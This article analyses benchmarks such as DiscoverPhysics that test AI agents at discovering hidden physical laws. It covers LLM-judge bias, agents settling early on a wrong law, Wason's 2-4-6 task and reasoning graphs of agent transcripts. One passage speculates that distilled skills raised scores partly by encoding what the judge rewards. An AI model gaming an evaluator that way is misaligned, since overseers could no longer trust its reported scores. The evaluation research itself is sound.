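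The pass rates differ more, but they are based on few worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds within five attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 8. If Claude Opus 4.7 solved the same eight and three more, the models differ on only three worlds, and two equally good models would split those three to none, in either direction, one time in four. The errors stated for the pass rates are small, at 0.3 percentage points or less, but they do not rule out chance, because Wiemann and colleagues obtained them by drawing repeatedly from the same five attempts. Of 110 single attempts each, Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 29 and GPT-5.5 about 24. So GPT-5.5 solved fewer worlds, but it solved those more reliably, in three attempts out of five on average.

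The two scores mostly rise and fall together across all eleven models, with a rank correlation of about 0.64. The most striking exception is a pair of models far from the top. GPT-5.4's explanation score is twice that of gpt-oss-20b, but its prediction error is almost ten times larger, and both gaps are well outside the stated uncertainties. GPT-5.4 even predicts worse than an agent that always guesses the average position. This may simply be because a program that sends one particle far away scores worse than one in which hardly anything moves.

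Counting attempts gives firmer evidence about GPT-5.5. It met the prediction threshold in 35 of its 55 attempts on the public worlds, but only about 24 of its attempts across all 22 worlds passed on both scores. Even if all 24 were in public worlds, at least 11 of the 35 accurate laws had an explanation that failed. (The same calculation gives no minimum for Claude Opus 4.7, which has more passes overall than accurate laws in the public worlds.) However, ten of GPT-5.5's public attempts were in the two worlds with a fractional force, where Shetty and Braga-Neto's audit found that experiments could not establish what the rubric requires for top marks. These attempts could account for ten of the 11.

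### Runs in which the scores disagree

Wiemann and colleagues also print one complete result for each of the eleven public worlds, from a range of models. In ten of them, the law and the explanation either both pass or both fail. For example, in the world with ten invisible particles, GPT-5.5 missed them and attributed the motion to a central trap. Its explanation scored 0.2, and its predictions were far off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overlooked a constant push in one direction and also failed on both the law and the explanation.

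The exception is a run by Qwen3.5 in the two-particle fractional world. It submitted an inverse-square law with a mean squared error of 0.0005, which passed easily, and the judge gave its explanation 0.5. (The errors in these printed runs are probably raw squared distances that nobody has yet divided by the variance, because 0.0965 passes in one world while 0.0818 fails in another.)

The agent's law may well be exactly right, even though this result is classed as a good fit without understanding. The power law that Shetty and Braga-Neto give for this world is exactly the inverse square if α, the setting of the fractional operator, is 1/2. The size of the force also supports this. The agent estimated the constant in front as 0.16, and at α = 1/2 it is 1/(2π), or 0.159, which is the value that Wiemann and colleagues give for this world elsewhere.

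The judge took off points because the agent had not mentioned the fractional operator or the "slower decay" that supposedly distinguishes this world. If α is one half, the force decays faster than ordinary two-dimensional gravity, so the agent lost points for leaving out a feature that the world does not have.

The prediction score also has weaknesses, which appeared in two other worlds. In the world with a plain 1/r attraction, Claude Opus 4.7 earned full marks for its explanation and submitted the correct constant, 1/(2π). The final fit to four noisy trajectories then changed the constant to 0.191, which is 20 percent too high. The law still passed with a mean squared error of 0.0965, but most of that error presumably came from the fit.

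In the world with an attractive inverse-square force, which Wiemann and colleagues call the Coulomb world, a correct law was not enough to pass. Four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the force as proportional to p1 · p2/r² and failed on prediction all the same. One of the held-out tests sends the moving particle straight through the centre. There 1/r² grows without limit, so the outcome depends on how the program treats very small distances. The simulator softens the force slightly to avoid the infinity. A common way of doing this replaces 1/r² by

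r / (r² + ε²)^(3/2),

where ε is a small length. At a distance equal to ε, the softened force is only 35 percent of the unsoftened one, while at a distance of 1 the two are practically the same. One of GPT-5.5's programs had no softening and flung the particle out to x = −252. Another used ε = 0.02, which did not match the simulator's treatment. The printed runs in two-particle worlds have only three test cases each, so one such trajectory is enough to ruin the average.

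It would be harsh to call this a failure to understand the force. The agent could have discovered the softening by firing particles at the centre, but the softening is part of the simulator's arithmetic, not the law the agent was looking for. The explanations in these runs also may not have earned full marks, because Wiemann and colleagues mention that both leading models did worse than others at explaining the Coulomb world.

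### How far to trust the judge

Claude Opus 4.6 judges every run. It does not compete, but three of the eleven contestants are Claude models, including the one with the highest explanation score, and a language model might favour explanations phrased the way it would phrase them. Wiemann and colleagues respond that when they allowed only 2, 4 or 8 rounds, the judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations above those of Claude Opus 4.7, and the order changed only at 16 rounds. They argue that a judge biased toward its own family would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but they grant that it does not fully resolve the concern.

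The reply makes a large bias implausible, but a small one is still possible. If the judge added 0.03 to every explanation by a Claude model, GPT-5.5 could still lead in the short sessions, where it was well ahead, but the order in the main table would be wrong, because the two models are only 0.02 apart there. No one has shown that the judge is precise enough to rank the two models on explanation.

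Wiemann and colleagues would ideally average the scores of several judge models, which would dilute the preferences of any one model family. Averaging would not help with the fractional world, because every judge would read the same rubric. To find errors of that kind, a physicist has to compare the rubric with the simulation, as Shetty and Braga-Neto did.

The judge has an advantage over simpler methods because it can recognise a correct answer in unexpected words. In the world with an outward push that grows with distance, Claude Opus 4.7 described an attraction of 8/r and a repulsion of 0.05 · r, without using the term "Hubble flow", the benchmark's name for this push. The judge recognised the two descriptions as equivalent, worked out that 8 is about 50/(2π), where 50 is the true strength of the source, and gave full marks. It could have accepted an equivalent description in the fractional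 world too but did not, probably because that world's rubric expressly lists an ordinary power law among the mistakes.

Software that looks for expected words would do worse. *PhysMent* (2026), a test in which language models investigate physical scenes interactively, uses a strict matcher that accepts a number within a tolerance and otherwise requires the answer to contain the expected text. The matcher rejected 15 answers that named the right object slightly differently, such as "2" instead of "object_2", and 35 that had a correct formula but a rounding difference. Restoring them required a separate set of written rules.

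### Reference answers and a second reader

DiscoveryWorld, which the research institute Ai2 released in 2024, grades understanding against reference answers. The agent plays a scientist in a space colony on the fictional Planet X. According to Ai2's April 2026 post *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery*, the benchmark has 120 tasks on eight topics. The tasks include finding the cause of an outbreak of illness and finding the mathematical relationship that governs a quantum reactor. The fictional setting keeps agents from relying on what they already know, and the details of each task, including the solution, change from run to run.

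DiscoveryWorld separately scores whether an agent completed the task, followed a scientific procedure, and understood what it had discovered. Wiemann and colleagues describe the third score as a comparison of the agent's knowledge with a reference that the designers wrote in advance. Separate scores matter because an agent might stop an outbreak by removing several suspected causes at once, without learning which of them made people ill. Comparing its knowledge with the reference would reveal that it hadn't identified the cause.

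Reference answers suit a discovery of this kind, where there is one correct cause. A law of motion is harder to grade this way because it can take many equivalent forms and an agent can get part of it right. The bands of DiscoverPhysics allow for partly correct laws but leave more to the judge. Ai2 reports that some of the best systems complete only about 20 percent of the harder tasks, while human scientists with advanced degrees solve about 70 percent. Ai2 says those systems were about a year old when the post appeared, and the comparison covers completed tasks rather than explanations.

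BoxingGym, another benchmark for agents that run experiments, tests an explanation by giving it to a second agent instead of a grader. The first agent explains what it has found, and the second, which has not done the experiments, must use the explanation to predict outcomes. BoxingGym measures the quality of the explanation by how well the second agent predicts.

This removes the dispute about wording. A reader who learns from Qwen3.5 that the force is 0.16 · (p1/p2)/r² can calculate an orbit, whether or not the text mentions a fractional operator. An explanation that sounds profound but omits the constants would help much less, though a rubric might reward it.

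But testing an explanation by how well a second agent predicts after reading it still measures prediction. If an agent passed on the earlier power law, which closely matches a screened force at distances between 1 and 2, its reader would predict very well in that range, though neither would know about the screening. The test can expose the error only if the reader has to predict at distances where the two laws differ. The result also depends on the reader's ability. A reader that cannot calculate the paths of several interacting bodies will fail even with a perfect explanation, and one that could have guessed the answers anyway will make a poor explanation look good. To correct for this, an evaluator can have the same reader predict without any explanation and measure the improvement.

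An evaluation can also skip the written explanation and grade only what the submitted program does. *Unsatz* (2026) does this, so any program equivalent to the true one passes. Of the 230 programs that passed its hidden tests, 224 had different terms from the true program, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. An evaluator who compared formulas term by term would have rejected almost all of them. But a reader can often learn little about the true program's form from a program that behaves correctly, which is the reason to want an explanation.

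### Later models and methods

The table of eleven models dates from spring 2026. Other researchers have since adopted the benchmark, and *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses the same two thresholds. Results for newer models are scarce. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on two worlds with the same judge. Working alone, the model had a mean explanation score of 0.52 in the world where the force changes sign and 0.58 in the ring of particles with a fractional force.

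Chandra and colleagues then gave the model written skills that a language model had distilled from earlier attempts, and the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.92. The second score is puzzling because it is for the ring, one of the two fractional worlds. The agent must have obtained the description the rubric calls for from somewhere other than its measurements. If feedback on the earlier attempts reflected the judge's grades, the skills might have hinted at that description, and part of the gain would then come from knowing what the judge rewards.

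Zhao and colleagues got their main results by changing the procedure GPT-5.5 follows, rather than by using a newer model. Their method, EvoSCM, makes the agent maintain several rival laws as explicit diagrams with equations and choose experiments for which these laws predict different outcomes. The mean explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.75, the normalised error fell from 0.028 to 0.0003, and the share of worlds passed within five attempts rose from 27.3 to 63.6 percent.

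These figures should not be compared directly with the earlier ones. Even without the method, GPT-5.5 scores lower here than it did for Wiemann and colleagues. One example in Zhao and colleagues' paper continues to round 59, although the original limit was 16. They also state that they used 22 worlds, but every pass rate over five attempts is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that they tested only the public half.

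In Zhao and colleagues' own comparison, however, one method improved a model's predictions while its explanation score fell. ModelSMC, a rival method that searches for probabilistic models, reduced GPT-5.5's prediction error by about a third, from 0.028 to 0.018, but the explanation score dropped from 0.52 to 0.43. The pass rate over five attempts stayed at 27.3 percent. Zhao and colleagues report no uncertainties for these averages, so the drop in the explanation score could be partly chance.

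GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, has been evaluated on a related test. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), agents explore a world with altered physical laws and write a report. A language-model judge reads the report and the full record of the exploration, then grades separately whether the stated laws are correct and whether the evidence the agent collected supports them. An agent that guesses the laws correctly can therefore still fail on the evidence.

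GPT-6 Astra stated the laws correctly in 19.0 percent of cases, and its evidence was adequate in 97.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 was correct nearly as often, at 16.7 percent, but the judge never found its evidence sufficient, so it was credited with no discoveries. This large gap in evidence may partly reflect how the two models write their reports. Even so, scoring only the final explanation would have given them nearly equal scores.

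## How an agent settles early on a law and then only tunes it

The score for a final answer does not show how the agent reached it. An agent can arrive at a wrong law by settling on one structure before the evidence has ruled out the alternatives, and then changing only the numbers. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 does this. Their data support the suspicion less well than one might expect, and some of the clearest cases come from Claude Opus 4.7.

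### From a first guess to a settled law

The oscillator world of DiscoverPhysics is a convenient place to follow the process, because its true law is short. A source at the origin acts on a moving particle with the acceleration

a = −0.796 · (p1/p2) · cos(πt/2) / r,

where t is the time and p1 and p2 are again the source's strength and the particle's inertia. The force attracts at first, repels from t = 1 to t = 3, and repeats every four units of time.

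An agent usually starts with a sweep, releasing particles at several distances r from the source and measuring their positions soon afterwards. They have all moved toward the source, by amounts proportional to 1/r. A steady 1/r attraction is a sensible guess at this stage.

This guess then shapes the next experiments. If the force is steady, the main unknown is the constant k in front of 1/r. Short measurements seem well suited to determining it, because the particle has hardly moved and r is nearly constant. But at short times the steady force and the oscillating one predict almost the same motion. The table shows how far a particle with p1 = p2 moves toward the source after being released from rest at r = 10, with k = 0.796 in both laws.

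| Time t | Oscillating force | Steady 1/r force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00158 | 0.00159 |
| 0.5 | 0.0094 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.637 |

At t = 0.2 the laws' predictions differ by less than 1 percent. Measurement noise would hide a difference that small, so repeating the experiment many times would barely change the odds between the two laws.

Suppose the agent first estimates k as 0.6 and the fitting tool raises it to 0.79. Without noise, this reduces the squared error on the short measurements more than a thousandfold. An agent may read the drop as confirmation that the force is steady, but it only shows that 0.79 fits better than 0.6 within the same law. At t = 4 the particle is back where it started. The law puts it 0.48 too close to the source with k = 0.6 and 0.63 too close with k = 0.79, so tuning has made the long-range prediction worse.

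Two measurements that agree can mislead in the same way. In the world where space pushes everything in one direction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculated the strength of the central pull twice, from the first movements of resting probes and from the speed of the particles circling the centre. It got 7.96 both times, which is correct, and called the value confirmed. But the circling particles start at the speed that a circular orbit under the central pull alone requires. That speed doesn't depend on the push, and the law the model submitted left the push out.

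### Two runs that differ only by chance

Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the oscillator world that differed only in random seed. Both began with a broad sweep. In one run, the model noticed that the particles' velocities rose and fell over time, and it ordered much longer measurements to find the period. In round 3 it concluded that the force depends explicitly on time and requested a fit. It checked the result in round 4 and submitted the correct law.

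In the other run, the model guessed a 1/r force from the short-time behaviour. It then requested measurements at very short times, where the oscillation is undetectable. A fit request in round 3 failed with an error. The model kept the same law, moved to even shorter times in round 4, and submitted the law in round 5, although it could have continued to round 16.

In this run the experiments narrowed around a guess, but a falling error didn't mislead the agent, because the fit never ran and the model became confident without it. The failure also can't be a fixed trait of the model, since the other run used the same model, world and instructions. Much depended on what the model happened to notice in the first sweep. In yet another run in this world, it submitted a steady central force after only two rounds. GPT-5.5, the model under suspicion, found the oscillation and its period in the run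 that Wiemann and colleagues print.

### Warning signs in the failed runs

In the oscillator run, the chosen experiments contained no sign of trouble. Other failed runs did contain signs, and the agents passed over them.

One such sign is a fit that stops improving while the error is still large. In the world with three hidden classes of particles, the classes act on a probe with relative strengths of +1, +3 and −2. GPT-5.5 proposed laws in which every particle had the same strength, and four fits in a row got stuck at a loss (the squared error that the routine minimises) of about 13. Two printed runs with an essentially correct law ended with a loss below 0.01, though losses in different worlds are not strictly comparable because particles travel different distances. A single strength cannot reproduce a mixture of attraction and repulsion, so a fifth fit of the same kind would not have helped.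 All ten runs of the two leading models in this world failed with laws that gave every particle the same strength.

A parameter can also drift to a wrong value. In the world with the screened force, Claude Opus 4.7 found the correct form, with a parameter α that is one over the screening length and should be 0.5. But its program set the overall strength of the force to α/(2π), leaving only α adjustable. The final fit lowered α to 0.275, which Wiemann and colleagues attribute to a missing constant in the strength. The force is then about 12 percent stronger at a distance of 1, and about seven times stronger at a distance of 10, than with α at 0.5. A separate constant would have let the fit adjust the strength without changing the screening length. Noise may have contributed too, since the final fit uses only a few trajectories.

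In one of the worlds with a fractional force, the model had worked out that the constant should be 1/(2π), or 0.159. Its fit gave 0.060, but the model still submitted the law in round 5.

In the world with ten invisible particles, Claude Opus 4.7 measured accelerations close to the visible particles that were 6.7 times as large as these particles could produce. It attributed the excess to noise and to the chaotic effects of close encounters. This explanation had some basis, since close encounters do amplify small errors, but the noise in these runs affected only the reported positions. The velocities were exact, which an agent could have discovered by repeating one experiment and comparing the results.

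The same model did make such a check in a separate trial, in the world with the constant push and 50 percent noise. It ran two identical experiments, found that their results differed, and considered whether noise or chaos was the cause. It then planned long measurements with a large signal and many repetitions to average. Wiemann and colleagues report that its explanations in that world stayed good even at this noise level.

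### More rounds and random experiments

These cases are anecdotes from single runs, but the diagnosis of GPT-5.5 is based on an experiment in which Wiemann and colleagues limited agents to 2, 4, 8 or 16 rounds. With each increase, Claude Opus 4.7 passed more worlds, explained them better and predicted more accurately. GPT-5.5 led in both prediction and explanation in the shorter sessions. Beyond 4 rounds, its explanations and pass rate did not improve significantly, but its prediction error continued to fall. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to "lock in a candidate law early and refine its parameters" instead of revising its understanding of the world.

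Early commitment would produce this pattern, but so would other processes. The error is a geometric mean over all worlds. If GPT-5.5 had the right law in half of them after four rounds, and more data then reduced the error in those worlds tenfold, the average would fall by a factor of about three even if the error in the other worlds stayed the same. In those improving worlds, the model would be doing good science by refining the numbers of a correct law. Telling the two processes apart would require the error for each world at each number of rounds, particularly for the worlds that the model explained wrongly.

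The explanations could also have stopped improving because the remaining worlds were too hard, or because no experiment could have led to a full score in them, as with the two fractional worlds. The limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds applied to separate sessions, so the curve does not show whether any single agent stopped revising its law after round 4.

The two models also ran at different default reasoning settings, "medium" for GPT-5.5 and "high" for Claude Opus 4.7. More reasoning per round could help an agent revise its law when new data arrive, which may explain part of the difference between the curves.

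In a second comparison, software drew the particles' starting conditions at random from a grid, and the agent could only analyse the results and propose laws. If an agent runs only experiments that its preferred law is sure to pass, random experiments should work about as well or better, because they sometimes test conditions where the law fails. Both leading models did better with their own experiments than with random ones. The advantage was larger for Claude Opus 4.7 and grew with the number of rounds. The open-source models did about equally well with either.

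GPT-5.5's experiments were therefore more informative than random ones, which rules out an extreme form of the diagnosis. Its smaller advantage is compatible with a milder form, but could also arise if GPT-5.5 extracts more from whatever data it gets and so depends less on choosing experiments well. Its strong results after two rounds suggest the second explanation. The comparison also randomises where particles start, whereas the oscillator run failed because of when the agent chose to measure them.

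### Fifty failed runs

Wiemann and colleagues also examined every run on the public worlds in which either of the two leading models missed the prediction threshold, 30 by Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 by GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 read each transcript together with the true law and briefly summarized what went wrong. In a separate pass, it used the summary to choose one main reason from a fixed list.

| Main reason for the failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
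|---|---|---|
| Did not consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program mishandled close approaches | 2 | 8 |
| Did not design experiments that discriminate between rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Program did not match the agent's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Took a real effect for noise | 4 | 0 |
| Did not act on signals from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting too soon | 3 | 0 |

In a second classification, the model sorted the runs by the stage at which each went wrong. It put 8 runs of Claude Opus 4.7 and 2 of GPT-5.5 in a category for agents that came across a contradiction and did not act on it.

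The classifier attributed more failures to Claude Opus 4.7 than to GPT-5.5 for neglecting discriminating experiments (8 to 1), ignoring contradictions (8 to 2) and stopping too soon (3 to 0), though one would expect these faults from a model that commits early. Wiemann and colleagues still regard the classification as consistent with their diagnosis that GPT-5.5 commits early, because it failed more often by not considering the right kind of law. That is a different fault from clinging to a law against the evidence, but the two are hard to separate in practice. An agent with only one kind of law in mind has no alternatives to test it against. Since the classifier had to choose a single reason, it may well have chosen the failure to consider the right law over the failure to run a discriminating experiment.

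The counts are small. If both models were equally prone to overlook the right kind of law, 15 such failures would split 9 to 6 or more unevenly about three times in five. With equally prone models, a split of 8 to 1 or worse would happen about one time in 25, and 8 to 2 or worse about one time in nine. The counts therefore give some statistical support to the claim that Claude Opus 4.7 is weak at designing experiments, but very little to the claim that GPT-5.5 lacks the right ideas.

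One of the two models being compared also did the classifying, which is awkward. A model biased toward itself would presumably have judged its own runs more leniently, but bias is not the only possible distortion. The classifier can count a contradiction as ignored only if it finds it in the transcript. If GPT-5.5's transcripts record less of its reasoning, they will contain fewer dismissed doubts, whether or not the model had them. Wiemann and colleagues have released the individual classifications so that others can check them.

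The selection of runs matters more, because all 50 missed the prediction threshold. The table therefore excludes runs in which an agent commits early to a law and tunes it well enough to predict accurately, which is the behaviour in question. The DiscoverPhysics website describes low error with a poor explanation as "fitting without conceptual understanding". GPT-5.5 had at least 11 such runs, though most of them may come from the fractional worlds. Reading those transcripts would test the diagnosis much more directly than reading the 20 in the table.

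### Never considered, dismissed or not tested

The label of early commitment covers at least three different failures, which call for different remedies.

The right law may never have occurred to the agent. In the world with ten invisible particles, no failed run of either model proposed hidden sources. Claude Opus 4.7 exaggerated the pull of the visible particles until its law matched the motion far away. GPT-5.5 instead proposed a law with a central trap, which used all five permitted parameters, including the force's exponent. Better experiments alone might not have helped these agents, because an agent has to consider invisible bodies before it can treat a measurement as evidence for them.

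Or the agent may have had the idea and dropped it. In the world with three classes, the agent in two runs worked out from the data that the particles pull with different strengths, then discarded this as overfitting. This caution was partly reasonable, because a law with a separate strength for each of 30 particles has 30 adjustable numbers, six times the limit. But the particles fall into three classes, so the agent could have written each particle's class into the program and fitted only three strengths. It needed to group the strengths it had found before deciding whether the pattern was real.

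Finally, the agent may not have run the decisive experiment. In one run in the world with a plain 1/r attraction, Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that p2 has no effect. It had no basis for this because it had never changed p2 while keeping p1 and the distance fixed, and its law was missing the factor 1/p2. In the world with three classes, neither model released a probe close to a single isolated particle, which would have measured that particle's strength directly.

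The two classifications of the 50 runs show how easy it is to confuse these failures. In the table, 15 runs failed because the agent did not consider the right kind of law. In the classification by stage, only 8 runs fall under "never considered the right class of hypothesis", 5 by GPT-5.5 and 3 by Claude Opus 4.7. At least 7 of the 15 must therefore have gone wrong at another stage, perhaps because the agent saw the relevant signal but drew the wrong inference from it.

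### The 2-4-6 task

Psychologists studied this behaviour in people long before language models existed. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down more triples, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each triple followed it. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

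Six students gave the correct rule in their first announcement and 22 gave a wrong one, most often that the numbers increase by two. One announced nothing. A student who suspected that the numbers increase by two would try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear each time that the numbers conform. The actual rule was that the numbers are in increasing order, which all such triples satisfy, so the student could go on forever without meeting a contradiction. Trying a triple such as 1, 2, 10 would have refuted the guess.

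The students who were wrong at first had tried 3.7 triples on average, against 8.0 for those who were right, and 15 of the 22 had not tried any triple that conflicted with their own reasons. For 18 of the 22, the reason they gave for their first triple became at least part of the rule they announced. Even after students heard that a rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted that rule in just over half the cases.

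Some of Wason's subjects restated a rejected rule in other words. One student first announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two. Told that this was wrong, she announced that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which a failed spell would have worked if somebody had pronounced it correctly. An agent that repeatedly refits the same 1/r law does something similar, except that it changes the fitted numbers rather than the wording.

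But of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right the next time. Wason pointed out that an experimenter had told them they were wrong, an advantage scientists lack. An agent in DiscoverPhysics isn't told whether its law is right before it submits.

### When looking for confirmation is reasonable

Many psychologists took Wason's result as proof of a general bias toward confirmation. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues that the result is due in large part to the design of the task. The paper calls a test positive if it tries a case that should have the property if the hypothesis is true, and negative if it tries a case that should not. Whether a positive test can reveal an error depends on how the guessed rule relates to the true one.

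| Guess: "increasing by two" | True rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Increasing numbers | No | Yes, e.g. 2, 4, 7 |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Yes, e.g. 1, 3, 5 | No |
| Overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes, e.g. 1, 3, 5 | Yes, e.g. 4, 6, 2 |

Wason chose a true rule so general that almost every natural guess is too narrow, so positive tests, which try cases that fit the guess, can't reveal the mistake. If the guess is too broad, negative tests, which try cases that don't fit it, can't reveal the mistake. Klayman and Ha conclude that positive testing is often a good rule of thumb, though it leads to systematic errors in tasks like Wason's.

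Their analysis also clarifies what went wrong in the oscillator world. The claim "The force is a steady 1/r attraction" is too broad, since it holds approximately at short times and fails at long ones. Measuring at t = 4 would have been a positive test, because the agent would have expected the law to hold there too, and it would have refuted the law at once. The agent needed to test its law at times when a rival would have predicted something else, which it could have done without becoming sceptical or looking for exceptions.

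Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues in which people succeeded far more often than usual at Wason's task, even though they ran fewer negative tests. The experimenters told them that there were two rules, DAX and MED. DAX was any increasing sequence and MED was everything else. The participants ran positive tests of both hypotheses, and a positive test of one was informative about the other. Keeping a rival law under consideration, as Zhao and colleagues' method for DiscoverPhysics requires, may help an agent for the same reason.

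### Language models on Wason's task

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven set-ups of language models from 2024 and 2025 to find hidden rules for number triples. In each of up to 45 turns, the model stated its current guess and then proposed a triple. Like Wason, they measured how much a model tried to refute its guesses by the ratio of triples that conflicted with the current guess to triples that agreed with it. Models with a higher ratio tended to find the rule more often.

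The effect of longer reasoning does not fit this pattern. Three sizes of the model Qwen3 can work either with or without writing out a chain of thought first:

| Model | Rules found, without thinking (%) | Rules found, with thinking (%) | Ratio, without thinking | Ratio, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 34 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 41 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

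With thinking, the models found more rules even though they tried less often to refute their guesses. They may have drawn better conclusions from each answer or made better guesses. The scoring also favors frequent guessing, because a rule counts as found if any guess in the 45 turns is correct. Unlike Wason's students, the models had no reason to hold back a guess until they were confident.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies from research on people. One is the pair of rules called DAX and MED, and the other is an instruction to make the next triple the opposite of the last one in some respect. They report that such instructions raise average success from 42 to 56 percent, figures that match the six set-ups with thinking. The instructions apparently help only models that can make use of them, since the average for the five set-ups without thinking stays at about 19 percent, and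 Qwen3-32B without thinking fell from 33 to 10 percent with the two rules.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses words instead of numbers, partly because language models have very probably read about the 2-4-6 task. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and have to discover that the hidden category is animals, when vertebrates would fit as well. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75 percent of 100 games. Positive tests made up 27 percent of its tests, compared with 66 to 82 percent for models without extended reasoning. Across the twelve models, those that used a larger share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games (rank correlation of −0.78).

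The games deliberately start from examples that suggest too narrow a category, so Klayman and Ha would expect negative tests to help here. The result does not establish that negative testing is better in general, and Bertolazzi and colleagues do not claim that it is. They also had a language model compare each guess with the hidden category. In lost games, the guesses more often overlapped only partly with the true category or missed it entirely. Many were about spelling, for example that all the words start with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one spelling guess in 92 percent of the games it lost. Some of this is a consequence of losing, because lost games last the full 20 turns and leave more chances for such guesses. Still, it resembles the failures in DiscoverPhysics in which the agent searched among the wrong kind of laws, and more negative tests would not by themselves have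 supplied the right kind.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Still, an agent should not give up its law whenever a measurement disagrees. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the law and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviations. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within one degree of it.

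The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun moves around about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's law predicts. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers spent decades looking for it inside Mercury's orbit. They called it Vulcan. The astronomer Asaph Hall tried parameter refinement instead. In 1894 he pointed out that changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016 would produce Mercury's motion, but this value later turned out not to fit the Moon's. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, which replaces the gravitational force with the curvature of space and time.

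Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind uses this episode to argue that language models cannot bring about scientific revolutions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he reasons that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had no reason to overthrow Newton's physics, which had passed very precise tests. It would have explained Mercury's orbit by inventing a planet, as the astronomers did.

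In 1859, thirteen years after Neptune was discovered, a hidden planet was also the most promising explanation for the misfit in Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier's reasoning about Mercury was no worse than his reasoning about Uranus. In both cases he explained a misfit by proposing a planet that astronomers could look for with a telescope. Their failure to find Vulcan, the planet he proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, gradually counted against him. The agent in the oscillator world had made no comparable claim when it submitted its 1/r law.

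An agent that followed Le Verrier and looked for hidden bodies would have been right in the world with ten invisible particles, but in the oscillator world it might wrongly blame a hidden body for the changing force. Releasing particles on opposite sides of the source would expose the mistake, because an oscillating central force pushes both outward at the same moment, while a distant hidden body pulls both in the same direction.

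## Reading the record of an agent's reasoning

Wiemann and colleagues' classifier labelled each failed run with one main reason for the failure and left out the runs that predicted well. An evaluator can instead label every step of every run, successful or not, and study how the steps connect. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* for agents working on problems in chemistry, materials science and electronics. They argue that an evaluator cannot tell from the answer's score whether an agent tested its hypotheses or looked the answer up.

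The problems come from eight domains. In four, the agent carries out a known procedure: simulating the motion of atoms, placing a molecule on a catalyst surface, training a model to predict the energy of a material, or operating an atomic force microscope. In a fifth, the agent plans how to synthesise a target molecule within a budget. The other three require the agent to discover a hidden structure, and these are the closest to the worlds of DiscoverPhysics. The agent has to identify a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution from their reactions, or the layout of a resistor network from resistances measured between pairs of points.

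The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b, none of which was current by autumn 2026. Each model worked within two agent designs. In one, called ReAct, the model writes out its thoughts between tool calls. In the other, it calls tools through a structured interface and need not explain its reasoning. Over more than 25,000 runs, the agents did best on tasks with a known procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ReAct averaged a perfect 1.00 for building surfaces. It scored 0.60 for identifying ions when there were few candidates and 0.28 when there were fifteen or more.

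### From a transcript to a graph

To analyse the agents' reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read transcripts in overlapping windows of 20 messages and label what each message does. It labelled a revisable explanation as a hypothesis, an action that seeks information as a test, whatever a tool returns as evidence, and an interpretation that goes beyond repeating the evidence as a judgment. It then drew arrows between these, for example from a hypothesis to the test that examines it, from evidence to the judgment it informs, or from an old hypothesis to its replacement. It had to support every label and arrow with a quotation.

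Software then searches the resulting graph for patterns. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that its unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. The simulated spectrum of that ester had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The model wrote that the molecule was not an isopropyl ester, but then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. In the graph, an arrow marks the contradiction, but no arrow leads from the contradicted hypothesis to a new one.

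The annotating model may normally label only what the transcript states, but it may infer a commitment from the agent's actions. If those actions imply that the agent has settled on an answer without full support and refuses to revise it, the annotating model adds a commitment to the graph, with the passage that implies it and a short explanation. The pattern "premature commitment", in which an agent commits to a hypothesis without testing it first, occurred in 5 percent of transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10 percent from GPT-4o and 11 percent from gpt-oss-120b.

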